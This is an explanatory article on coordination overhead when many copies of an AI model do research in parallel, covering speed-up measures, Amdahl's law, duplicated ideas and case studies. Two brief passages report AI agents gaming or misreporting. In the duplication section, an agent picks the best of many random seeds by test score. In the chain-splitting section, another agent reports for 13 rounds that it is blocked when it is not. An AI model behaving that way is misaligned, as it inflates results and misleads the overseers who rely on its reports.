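# Coordination overhead among many parallel AI research agents

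## What parallel AI researchers are and how their output is measured

Coordination overhead is the effort a group spends dividing its work, keeping its members informed and combining their results. *The Mythical Man-Month* made the problem famous among software engineers in 1975, with Frederick Brooks's warning that adding people to a late project makes it later. The problem now arises for artificial intelligence too, because a company that has trained a model can run as many copies of it as its computers can hold. If one copy can do research, thousands can do it at once, which should make research many times faster.

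Wen, Qiu and colleagues claim in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that thousands of AI researchers working in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours, though their own experiment used nine. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times the mental labour. Teams of thousands of agents already exist. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (October 2026) describes agents searching in parallel through data from millions of brain cells.

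More researchers do not necessarily make research faster. A second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because two copies of the same paper are worth no more than one. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Philip Trammell (2026) concludes that extra researchers speed up progress only to the extent that someone can split the research into different useful tasks, carry them out simultaneously and recombine the results.

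### The parts of a team

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, where it acts, sees the result and acts again. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, for example, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) asked agents for the smallest program that can still recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. An agent working alone writes a program, runs it on test images, checks its accuracy and file size, changes something, and runs it again.

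The agent reads and writes text in tokens, each about the length of a short word or part of a longer one. The amount of work done in a run is also usually measured in tokens. The agent can take only a limited number of tokens into account at a time, and this limit is called its context window. In the research system that Anthropic described in 2025, the limit was 200,000 tokens. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that the lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory at the start because the system cuts off any text beyond the limit.

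Four agents can work on the digit program in parallel. Each is a copy, a running instance of the same model with the same weights (the numbers fixed by training). But each copy has its own context window, so the others don't know what it has found until it tells them. One of the four may serve as lead agent, which divides the work, assigns the parts and combines the results. It might ask one copy to use fewer weights in the digit program, another to store each weight in fewer bits and a third to shorten the surrounding code. Park and colleagues used four agents with no leader or set roles, which left notes and files for one another in a shared directory. Together, the agents produced a program of 1,957 bytes that read 99.4% of the test digits correctly. The best of four agents working separately needed 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution on record needed 2,461.

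The four together are a team, which many writers call a "swarm". The software around them, the harness, consists of their tools, their shared storage, the rules about who may change what, and the means of restarting an agent that has crashed. Harnesses vary a good deal. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, each agent had its own isolated computer, posted its findings to a common forum and uploaded snapshots of its code for the others to borrow. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how 16 agents, working on a single shared body of code without a person steering them, wrote a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that can compile the Linux kernel.

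The amount of organisation people must build into the harness has changed quickly. Early versions of Anthropic's research system started 50 subagents for simple questions, and the agents distracted one another with constant updates. The engineers responded by writing detailed prompts, including rules on how many subagents to start. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that models trained to organise themselves would replace such hand-written rules. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026), who teaches and studies management, reports much the same from experience. He had expected that getting agents to work as a group would take careful design, like building a company, but now says he was wrong.

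### Faster, cheaper, or able to do more

The standard yardstick for a team comes from parallel computing. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, apply it to agents. Let T(1) be the wall-clock time, meaning the time from start to finish, that one agent needs for a result, and T(N) the time that a team of N needs for the same result. Then

speed-up: S(N) = T(1) / T(N)

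efficiency: E(N) = S(N) / N

A perfect team of four would have a speed-up of 4 and an efficiency of 1, but real teams fall short of this. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent did for the same performance. Suppose one agent uses 800,000 tokens to shrink the digit program to a target size. At 100,000 tokens an hour, this takes eight hours. A team of four would use 1.6 million tokens, or 400,000 each. Working in parallel at the same rate, they would finish in four hours, which is a speed-up of 2 and an efficiency of 0.5.

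More generally, if a team of N agents needs m times the tokens of a single agent, and all its members work without pause at the same rate, the speed-up is N/m and the efficiency is 1/m. A team of four therefore finishes sooner than one agent as long as it uses less than four times the tokens. Ord qualifies the halved time with the word "theoretically". The caveat is justified because agents that wait for one another lose hours that a token count does not measure.

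So the team in the example is faster but costs twice as much. Speed and cost are easy to confuse when researchers report tokens per agent. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which they call the efficient region, but total tokens kept rising as the teams grew, so a single agent used the fewest tokens overall. A low figure per agent also doesn't guarantee an early finish. When Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of up to five agents programming tasks whose parts mostly depended on one another, with the parts assigned in advance, the teams used on average 5.83 times the tokens of a single agent and were 1.13 times as fast.

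Solving harder problems is a separate gain from either of these, and speed-up cannot measure it. If one agent never finds the answer, T(1) is undefined and speed-up cannot be calculated. Park and colleagues report such cases from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, in which a team reliably solved a task that no single agent could. The usual measures for this gain are the share of problems solved and the best score reached, and both depend heavily on how many tokens each side had. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's finding that its research system outscored a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, but the system also used 3.75 times the tokens. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, accepts that more agents bring speed but doubts that they bring much else, because the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as teams grow.

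Comparing parallel agents with people does not show how much faster they work than a single agent would. Wen and colleagues gave nine agents a problem in which a strong model must learn from a weaker one. A score of 0 means no improvement on the weak model, and 1 means doing as well as training on correct answers would allow. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a total of 800 hours of agent work and at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. This is strong evidence that the agents could do the work, but calculating the speed-up would require the time one agent takes on the same problem.

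### What counts as coordination overhead

Coordination overhead is the effort a team of agents loses because its members must divide, share and combine work, or because they fail to do so. If all the extra tokens in Ord's example were lost this way, the overhead was half of the tokens the team used.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, have a formula for it. They take the amount of work the team does, subtract what a single agent does, and divide by the single agent's amount:

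O = (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%

(T here stands for work done, which they count in turns of reasoning, and no longer for wall-clock time.) By this formula, the team in the example has an overhead of 100%. Their measurements ranged from 58% for agents that exchanged no messages to 515% for teams with both a lead agent and direct messages between members. The agents in the 58% case can hardly have spent their extra work on discussion, and some of that work may have improved the result. The formula therefore measures all the extra work that comes from using a team, while coordination overhead is only the part that doesn't improve the result.

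Three other things also keep large teams from being fast, and the remedy for each is different.

Serial dependence is the need to finish one step before another can begin. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training runs took up to two hours each, and an agent building on a run's result had to wait for it, however many other agents were working. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) represents research as a graph in which each step unlocks later ones, and a coordinator assigns steps that are ready to agents that are free. One real search for a way to train a language model had about 723 steps in 17 layers, so at least 17 steps had to follow one another even with perfect coordination.

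Ideas also become harder to find as a field advances. In Chai's simulation of the search, about five in six changes improve on their predecessor near the start, compared with about one in three at the deepest layer. A single agent would face the same decline. Trammell points out that an experiment must be designed carefully to separate this decline from the effect of adding agents, and suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for the same fixed period to see how progress changes with group size.

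Output also depends on experiment compute, the computing power used to run experiments rather than the AI researchers themselves. A thousand agents with enough chips for ten training runs will spend most of their time waiting. The researchers Forethought interviewed expected experiment compute to be the likely bottleneck even with 900 times the mental labour. Naam cites a figure from OpenAI that fits this expectation. The company used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. A shortage of chips could explain the gap, but so could staff using most of the new tokens to write code.

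The rest is coordination overhead proper, which takes four forms. Agents duplicate effort when several try the same idea, since all but the first attempt are mostly wasted. They make conflicting edits when two change the same file at once and one version silently replaces the other. They lose information because each must condense what it has learned into a message, and the rest of the team never receives what the message omits. Errors spread when one agent builds on another's wrong result. Forecasting models commonly combine such losses into one exponent, the parallelism penalty λ, so that multiplying the number of researchers by N multiplies research effort by only N to the power λ.

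### Copies and colleagues

Copies of a model are in some ways much easier to coordinate than the people Brooks wrote about. A new member of a human team needs training, which usually takes up the time of the colleagues who know the project best. Trammell notes that a new copy can start with the same weights and context as the others. If one agent has spent an hour reading a codebase, the harness can copy its context window to a hundred more. Experiment logs and code are already in a form that every copy can read. Copies also presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Trammell expects the change from human to machine researchers to bring a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together, though there would still be a limit.

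However, copies have identical habits. Four copies with the same instructions to shrink the digit program are likely to start in the same place, whereas four people would probably start in different places, if only because they Learned their trade in different places. Wen and colleagues saw their agents converge on a few approaches unless each received its own direction at the start. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A shared bias also weakens checking, since a copy that reviews another's work is likely to miss what the other missed. Mieczkowski and colleagues add that language models tend to agree with one another when an argument would be more useful.

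Networks are far easier to alter than brains, and Trammell thinks further training could eventually make a team of agents more varied than a human team of the same size. For now, the more context the copies share, the less time they spend getting started and the more alike their next ideas will be.

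## Work that cannot be done at the same time

Even a team with no coordination overhead would usually fall short of a perfect speed-up, because some steps can't begin until others have finished. In a graph of these dependencies, each step is a point, and an arrow from step A to step B means that A must finish before B can begin. A step is ready once all the steps that point to it have finished.

Suppose a team wants a better recipe for training a small language model, and each agent has one machine that can train one model at a time. The team trains a baseline model and uses the result to choose eight possible changes. It tests each change in a separate run, then trains a final model with the changes that helped. Every run takes four hours, so one agent needs 40 hours for the ten runs. Eight agents can test the eight changes at once, which reduces the total to 12 hours. Adding a ninth agent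 would not reduce it further, because the baseline, one round of tests and the final run must still happen in order.

Those 12 hours are the length of the longest chain, the path through the graph that takes the most time. If L is that length, then

T(N) ≥ L and T(N) ≥ T(1) / N

Wall-clock time therefore cannot be shorter than the longest chain, so the speed-up cannot exceed T(1)/L. In the example, this limit is 40/12, or about 3.3.

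### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument about processors in 1967. If p is the share of the work that can be divided and N is the number of agents, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up as

S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If one agent would take time 1 to do all the work, and a fraction p of the work can be divided, the indivisible part takes 1 − p however many agents there are, while N agents working together finish the rest in p/N. The team's total time is therefore (1 − p) + p/N, and the speed-up is 1 divided by that total.

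| Share that can be divided (p) | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

If 90% of the work can be divided, 1,000 agents finish it about 9.9 times as fast as one agent, and no number of agents can finish it more than 10 times as fast. For 1,000 agents to be 500 times as fast, which is half of a perfect speed-up, about 99.9% of the work has to be divisible.

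The formula only approximates the graph. It assumes that agents can split the divisible part as finely as they like, which overestimates the possible speedup in the training example. There p is 0.8, so the formula's limit is 5, but the true limit stays at 3.3 because two agents can't share one test run. The formula also assumes that everyone else waits while one agent does the serial part. This is often too strict, since the others may have unrelated work to do.

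Amdahl's law also takes the size of the job as fixed. In 1988 John Gustafson objected that people with more processors tend to take on bigger jobs. A team of 1,000 agents could test 1,000 changes to the training recipe in the same 12 hours, instead of eight. But the final model would not be finished any sooner, and the other 992 changes would presumably be less promising than the eight the team would have picked first.

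### A test with teams of one to five agents

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested whether Amdahl's law predicts the speed-up of language-model teams. Their agents wrote software libraries for arithmetic, analysing sales data and drawing vector graphics. Every library had 20 short functions, and the researchers supplied a full specification and tests for each. Each team ran on a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

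They varied how many of the 20 functions formed a chain. In the highly parallel version (p = 0.9), only two did, and the other 18 were independent. The chain had ten functions in the mixed version (p = 0.5) and 16 in the highly serial one (p = 0.2). In the arithmetic chain, for example, each function called the one before it, starting with a function that adds two numbers and building up through sums and means to variances.

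In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the functions in advance, with each chain going to a single agent. The agents had nothing to negotiate, so differences between the versions should come from the structure of the task. As Amdahl's law predicts, teams gained most on the highly parallel version, less on the mixed one and least on the highly serial one, where the average speed-up was 1.13 and the law's limit is 1.25. Kim and colleagues had also found that teams do better on work that can be divided than on sequential work.

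But the teams did not get all of the available speed-up. On the highly parallel version, the typical speed-up across teams of different sizes was 2.19, while Amdahl's law predicts 1.8 for two agents and 3.6 for five. Most of the shortfall came from the GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams. The Claude teams were not measurably below the predicted curve.

The real shortfall is probably larger, because Amdahl's law underestimates the speedup possible on this task. Five agents could write four functions each, with one of them taking the chain of two. If all the functions took equally long, the team would finish five times as fast as a single agent. The law's figure is only 3.6 because it is based on four agents sitting idle while the fifth works through the chain.

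Slow agents, called stragglers, account for some of the loss. The agents worked in rounds, and in a typical round of the first experiment the slowest took 2.64 seconds longer than the average. The delay was 3.91 seconds on the mixed tasks and 1.73 seconds on the highly parallel ones. A slow agent causes more delay in a chain of dependent tasks, because every later step has to wait for it.

In the second experiment the agents chose their own functions, and the median speed-up fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent working alone. Serial dependence can't explain this, because under Amdahl's law extra agents may not help but they never slow the work down. The rest of the slowdown must be coordination overhead. The difference was greatest on the highly parallel tasks, where the teams had the most to gain.

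The run records show where the teams lost time. In one run, all three agents on a team claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round, and one planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. Agents also overwrote one another's files and attempted functions before the ones they depended on existed. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Self-organised teams sent more messages and had more rounds in which an agent talked but finished nothing. In one Gemini run, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, and several of them only congratulated another agent on completing a task. Letting agents choose their own work did help with stragglers, because a free agent could pick up tasks that a slow one had not started. The typical delay fell to 1.42 seconds.

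If anything, 0.88 makes the self-organised teams look better than they were, because it leaves out some of their worst runs. The researchers stopped any run that went on for too many rounds, repeated it up to twice, and excluded it if it still did not finish. All 91 repeats were for self-organised teams. However, 20 short functions are a small job, and negotiation would presumably take up a smaller share of a longer one.

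### A simulated search for a training recipe

Those teams had a complete list of functions and dependencies before they started. Researchers rarely have one, because they need the results of one experiment to know which is worth running next. Chai simulates this kind of work with graphs that grow by trial and error.

Each graph starts with a baseline recipe for training a model. Every later step is a variant of a parent step in the layer above, and steps that improved on their own parents get more variants. Some steps also combine changes from several earlier ones. A step's value is its best parent's value plus a random change. Deeper steps take longer, from 1 unit of time at the baseline to 10 in the last layer.

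The coordinator hands out steps as they become ready. Chai gives each run two scores. Coverage is the share of all steps the team has finished, and it suits a job where every part matters, such as a software library. The best score is the highest value among the finished steps, and it suits a search where only the best recipe will be used.

The simulation's rules imply a rough limit on how much a larger team could speed up full coverage. A chain from the baseline down through all 17 layers takes about 94 units of time, while the 723 steps of a typical graph take about 3,000 units in total. A team of any size could therefore finish the whole graph only a little over 30 times as fast as one agent. If every step took the same time, the limit would be 723/17, or about 43.

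A large team helps even less with the best score. The graph is widest about a quarter of the way down, where a layer has 80 or 90 steps, and narrows to a handful at the bottom. In a typical simulated graph, the best recipe lies 94% of the way down. Extra agents would have plenty to do in the middle of the search but very little at the depth of the best recipes, where the steps are also slowest. They could still explore more branches on the way down, making the team less likely to miss a good one.

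Chai fitted the shape of the graphs, meaning how steps branch and combine, to records of two real searches, one for a language-model recipe and one for an image-generation recipe. The best recipes lay 94% and 92% of the way down their graphs. The teams and their progress are simulated, and Chai chose the tenfold rise in the time per step. The limit of about 30 is therefore only as reliable as these settings, and it would be higher in a field with shorter chains. Chai claims only that the method can, under suitable conditions, give a rough estimate of the best structure for a team.

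### Chains in machine-learning research

Some machine-learning research can be split almost perfectly into parallel runs. In a sweep, researchers train the same model under different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. In a set of ablations, they remove a different component in each run to see what it contributes. With enough chips, fifty runs of either kind can happen at the same time because none depends on the result of another.

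Each update in a training run starts from the weights that the previous update produced, so the updates have to happen in order, though many chips can share the arithmetic within each one. More computing power therefore lets a laboratory run more experiments side by side, as Trammell points out, but shortening any one of them takes something like faster chips.

Experiments form a longer chain when researchers use the results of each one to design the next. The agents of Wen and colleagues worked for five days. If each run takes two hours, that is enough time for at most 60 runs in a row, whether the team has nine agents or nine thousand. Thinking and writing code between runs would lower the number further.

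Even a team with unlimited chips would struggle to avoid the chain by running every possible experiment at once, because the number of experiments grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Suppose a recipe needs ten decisions in a row, with ten options for each. A team that tests the options for one decision, keeps the best and moves on to the next needs 100 runs in ten rounds. Covering every combination in a single round would take ten billion runs. Trammell gives the extreme example of a model with 10 trillion weights, each a single bit. A store holding every possible version of that model would be so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

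### Shortening or splitting a chain

Better tools can shorten the work that must be done in sequence. Under Amdahl's law, if 10% of a job is serial, 1,000 agents give a speed-up of 9.9. Doing the serial part twice as fast raises this to 19.6, whereas using 10,000 agents instead raises it only to about 10. Faster chips shorten training runs. A model that thinks faster spends less time reading, planning and writing code, but its training runs take as long as before.

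Tools can also split a chain into parts that run in parallel. In Trammell's example, engineers at a robot factory want to raise its productivity. They normally have to try one improvement on the production line before they can plan the next, but an accurate simulator of the line would let them test many at once. He treats such tools as determining how many researchers a field can use at one time.

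Sometimes a careful specification lets an agent write later functions in a chain before the earlier ones are finished. In one of the runs by Mieczkowski and colleagues, an agent reported for 13 rounds in a row that it was blocked on the fifth function, although it had already written functions 6 to 16 and they passed their tests. It could write them early because the researchers had fixed every function's inputs and outputs in advance. The harness still made it wait for the earlier function to be marked as complete, so much of the required order came from the harness's rules rather than the work itself.

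Software teams can often settle such details beforehand. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes a redesigned harness at the coding company Cursor that breaks a large goal into a tree of parts. Agents using it rebuilt the database program SQLite about as well as agents using an older harness, at a fraction of the cost. This saving doesn't show whether the work took less time. Research is also harder to specify than a database, because nobody can write down the result of an experiment before running it.

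A team can still guess the result and start early on the work that would follow. A benchmark from the start-up Acyclic Labs measures how well models do this, which it calls "speculation". According to TrustList's *SwarmBench by Acyclic Labs* (2026), the company found that models coordinated so badly that a large team could do worse than a single agent. Even a well-coordinated team wastes work when it guesses wrong. If it prepares three possible follow-ups to an experiment and one turns out to be needed, it saves the waiting time but throws away the other two. If none is needed, it throws away all three and has to wait anyway.

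## Duplicated effort among identical copies

Agents that never have to wait for one another may still duplicate each other's work. In research, unlike in manufacturing, repeating work adds almost nothing, because findings are what economists such as Trammell call nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use them at once. If ten agents each spend a day discovering that a model trains better at a lower learning rate, they have used ten agent-days to learn what one agent could have found in a day and shared with the rest.

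Some repetition is worthwhile. A training run depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers that set the initial weights, so the same recipe scores slightly differently each time. A team that sees a small improvement has to repeat the run to find out whether it was luck. Each additional repeat helps less, because the uncertainty in the average score shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Four runs halve it, and halving it again takes sixteen in total.

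Repeats can also mislead a team that keeps only the best result, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. Wen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent trained models from many random starting points, picked the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation.

### Many attempts at one problem

Sometimes one success is all a team needs. In repeated sampling, a model attempts the same problem many times and the team keeps the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

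1 − (1 − q)^N

A model with a 1% chance of fixing a software bug on each attempt has a 92% chance of fixing it at least once in 250 independent attempts.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. One model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt result at the time was 43%. If every issue had been equally hard, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them, so the model evidently had almost no chance of solving some issues, however often it tried.

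Repeated sampling, in which a model attempts the same problem many times, works only if the attempts differ and there is a way to pick out the right answer. If all 250 attempts give the same wrong answer, they are no better than one. Programs can check formal proofs and fixes for software issues, but in work without such a checker, somebody has to read every attempt. Where both conditions hold, the attempts can run at the same time, so 250 attempts cost 250 times as much as one but take little longer.

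### How many different ideas a team tries

A team exploring a new field usually wants many different ideas. Suppose there are K ideas to try, all equally likely to occur to an agent, and each of N agents picks one without knowing what the others have picked. One agent misses a particular idea with probability 1 − 1/K, so all N agents miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)^N. Adding up the chance that somebody tries each idea gives the expected number of distinct ideas:

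D = K(1 − (1 − 1/K)^N)

If 1,000 agents each choose independently and at random from 200 ideas, they will try about 199 of them on average. About 800 agents will repeat what others are doing, and one more agent would have less than a 1% chance of adding anything new. With 1,000 ideas, the same team tries about 632 and misses the other 368, even though there is an idea for every agent. Even a team of 17 choosing from 200 ideas is more likely than not to include two agents with the same one.

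Agents that share a preference for the same few ideas do worse. If idea i occurs to an agent with probability p_i, the formula becomes

D = Σ (1 − (1 − p_i)^N)

where the sum runs over all K ideas. Making a popular idea more likely adds almost nothing, because somebody would have tried it anyway. Making a rare idea less likely means that the team will probably miss it. The table compares equally likely ideas with a case in which 20 favourites attract 90% of the picks.

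| Agents | 200 ideas, equally likely | 1,000 ideas, equally likely | 200 ideas, 20 favourites | 1,000 ideas, 20 favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 79 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 199 | 632 | 97 | 115 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 199 | 647 |

When identical agents favour the same ideas, 100 agents try about 30 different ideas, whether the field offers 200 or 1,000. Duplication hardly affects a team of ten, so an experiment with a small team may reveal little about how much work a large one would duplicate.

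### How often models have the same idea

An early measurement suggested that a model strongly favours a small set of ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, generate 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. The prompt included the titles of all earlier ideas and asked the model to avoid repeating them. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off as the model generated more.

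Expert reviewers nevertheless rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. The reviewers judged ideas one at a time, so their ratings are consistent with the duplication. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, points out that scoring the novelty of individual ideas cannot detect a shrinking pool of ideas.

To find duplicates, Si and colleagues converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated texts. They counted any idea that scored above 0.8 against an earlier one as a duplicate. The size of the pool of ideas a model draws on also depends on the question. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) estimates that the pool for one prompt asking for product ideas held about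 3,700 ideas, and that 13.8% of the model's output was repetitive.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to different models. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers.

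Random pairs are a poor baseline, however, because they usually answer different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves, but less than the original figures suggest.

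The same objection probably applies to Si and colleagues' count of 200 distinct ideas. They used a different embedding program and chose the threshold after inspecting examples, but they compared each late idea with thousands of earlier ones on the same topic. Even a small rate of false matches would add up, so the true number was probably higher.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label the ideas in the answers, which avoids embeddings. Of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% compared it to a river. Most of the many other comparisons were rare, as in the table's columns where some answers are favoured. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people often compare it to a river too. Nobody has yet collected a reliable set of human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear how much more repetitive the models are than people.

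Scientific hypotheses are closer to what a research team needs. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models from four companies the full text of about 100 papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses extending each paper. For the materials papers, repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for answers from different companies' models. For the biology papers, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. The small gap between the two figures in each field is more informative than their size, because hypotheses about the same paper naturally share much of their vocabulary.

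Some ideas rarely appear in any model's output. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) examines null hypotheses, which propose that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect. Human scientists seldom write them, and every model in the study wrote them even less often. A thousand copies would presumably neglect the same negative results. The study also found that hypotheses from models without a reasoning step were the most alike, so newer models may produce somewhat more varied hypotheses.

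Agents can be just as predictable in what they do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game-building team in which 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, researchers asked each agent to create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

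### Sixteen agents and one bug

Agents can also duplicate work because they see only one problem to work on. This happened to the 16 Claude agents that wrote a C compiler for Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code in an isolated environment and sent finished changes to a shared repository. When an agent finished a task, the harness started a new session and the agent looked for something else to do. There was no lead agent, and the agents communicated only through files in the repository. In two weeks they produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000.

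An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same one, git, the software that manages the repository, forced the second to choose another. The claims mattered because agents usually chose what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem, which is likely to be the same for every copy.

The compiler had to pass hundreds of independent tests, so at first each agent could work on a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite.

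The agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because it was a single giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents got no further than one would have. Having agents claim tasks can't spread them out when there is only one task. Sixteen human programmers would presumably have run into the same bug.

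Carlini used GCC, a compiler known to work, to make the work divisible again. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel ran, the agents' compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it failed, the test program could switch some of those files to GCC and try again to narrow down where the bug was. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files at the same time. Afterwards they still had to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

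The agents also often wrote functions that the compiler already had, and Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Carlini doesn't report how much of the $20,000 was spent on repeated work. The remedy for the kernel is hard to copy in research because it relied on a finished compiler that could already compile the kernel. A team looking for a better training recipe has no finished recipe to test its parts against.

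### Sending agents in different directions

If every agent claims an idea that no other agent has taken, N agents try N different ideas until the pool runs out. With 1,000 agents and 1,000 ideas, all 1,000 get tried. Without claims, the agents would try 632 if all ideas were equally likely to be chosen, and 115 if the agents shared 20 favourites. But the agents still have to think of the unclaimed ideas and notice when two descriptions mean the same thing. Si and colleagues included titles in their prompt that were in effect a list of claims, and their model still mostly repeated itself.

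A person can instead give each agent a different starting point. Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents on the problem of training a strong model with a weaker one. In one team, each agent had its own vague direction, such as using tools to examine a model's internal workings or changing how much weight each training example received. This team scored 0.97. The team without directions scored almost three times the human researchers' 0.23, or a little under 0.7, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

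Wen and colleagues also sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families. Nine agents choosing at random among eleven families would cover about six at a time, by the formula above. The agents without directions soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The experiment had only one team of each kind, so chance may explain part of the difference in scores.

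More detailed instructions made things worse. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool again leaned heavily towards self-training. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed, and agents that were committed to them kept wasting computing power on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have redirected it.

A model can choose the directions itself. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) had models propose five broad directions for a creative task, such as inventing a slogan or finding new uses for a shoe, and then divided 150 answers equally among the directions. They also told the models to make each answer stand out from others they might give. About seven of these answers were spread as evenly over the possible themes as 150 independent ones, while about 18 were needed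 with the instruction alone. For GPT-5.4, the full method used 1.6 times as many tokens as independent answers. However, slogans are much easier to vary than experiments, and the study measured how evenly the answers were spread, not how many good ideas they contained.

Rewording a prompt has a smaller effect on the ideas themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for metaphors that avoided clichés, or that other models would be unlikely to produce. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas, which is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same variety, rose from 3.3 to about 4, an increase too small to rule out chance.

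Agents that communicate can avoid repeating each other's work, but they can also converge, for instance on an early leader. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that interaction itself narrowed the range of ideas that groups explored. Groups influenced by authority figures produced less varied ideas than groups made up mostly of junior members. The researchers recommend preserving independence and disagreement.

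In a search for security flaws, agents that communicated did at least as well as agents working separately. Anthropic gave a team of 45 agents a shared forum and let them choose where to look in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's flaws were in places the separate agents hadn't been told to look, and without those, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The team found 12 of the separate agents' 21 flaws, so the separate agents added only nine to the team's 266. Anthropic considers the overlap of 12 small and calls the methods largely complementary.

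Another remedy is to mix different models or give copies different roles. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested small models that answered questions by voting or debating. Two varied agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. On a set of school maths problems, increasing a voting team from 2 to 16 agents with the same role raised accuracy only from 86.5% to 89.7%, while eight agents with different roles reached 93.7%. Yang and colleagues explain this by counting the independent lines of reasoning, c, which does not increase when an added agent reasons just like an existing one. If each new line has probability α of supplying missing evidence, at most (1 − α)^c of the original uncertainty remains.

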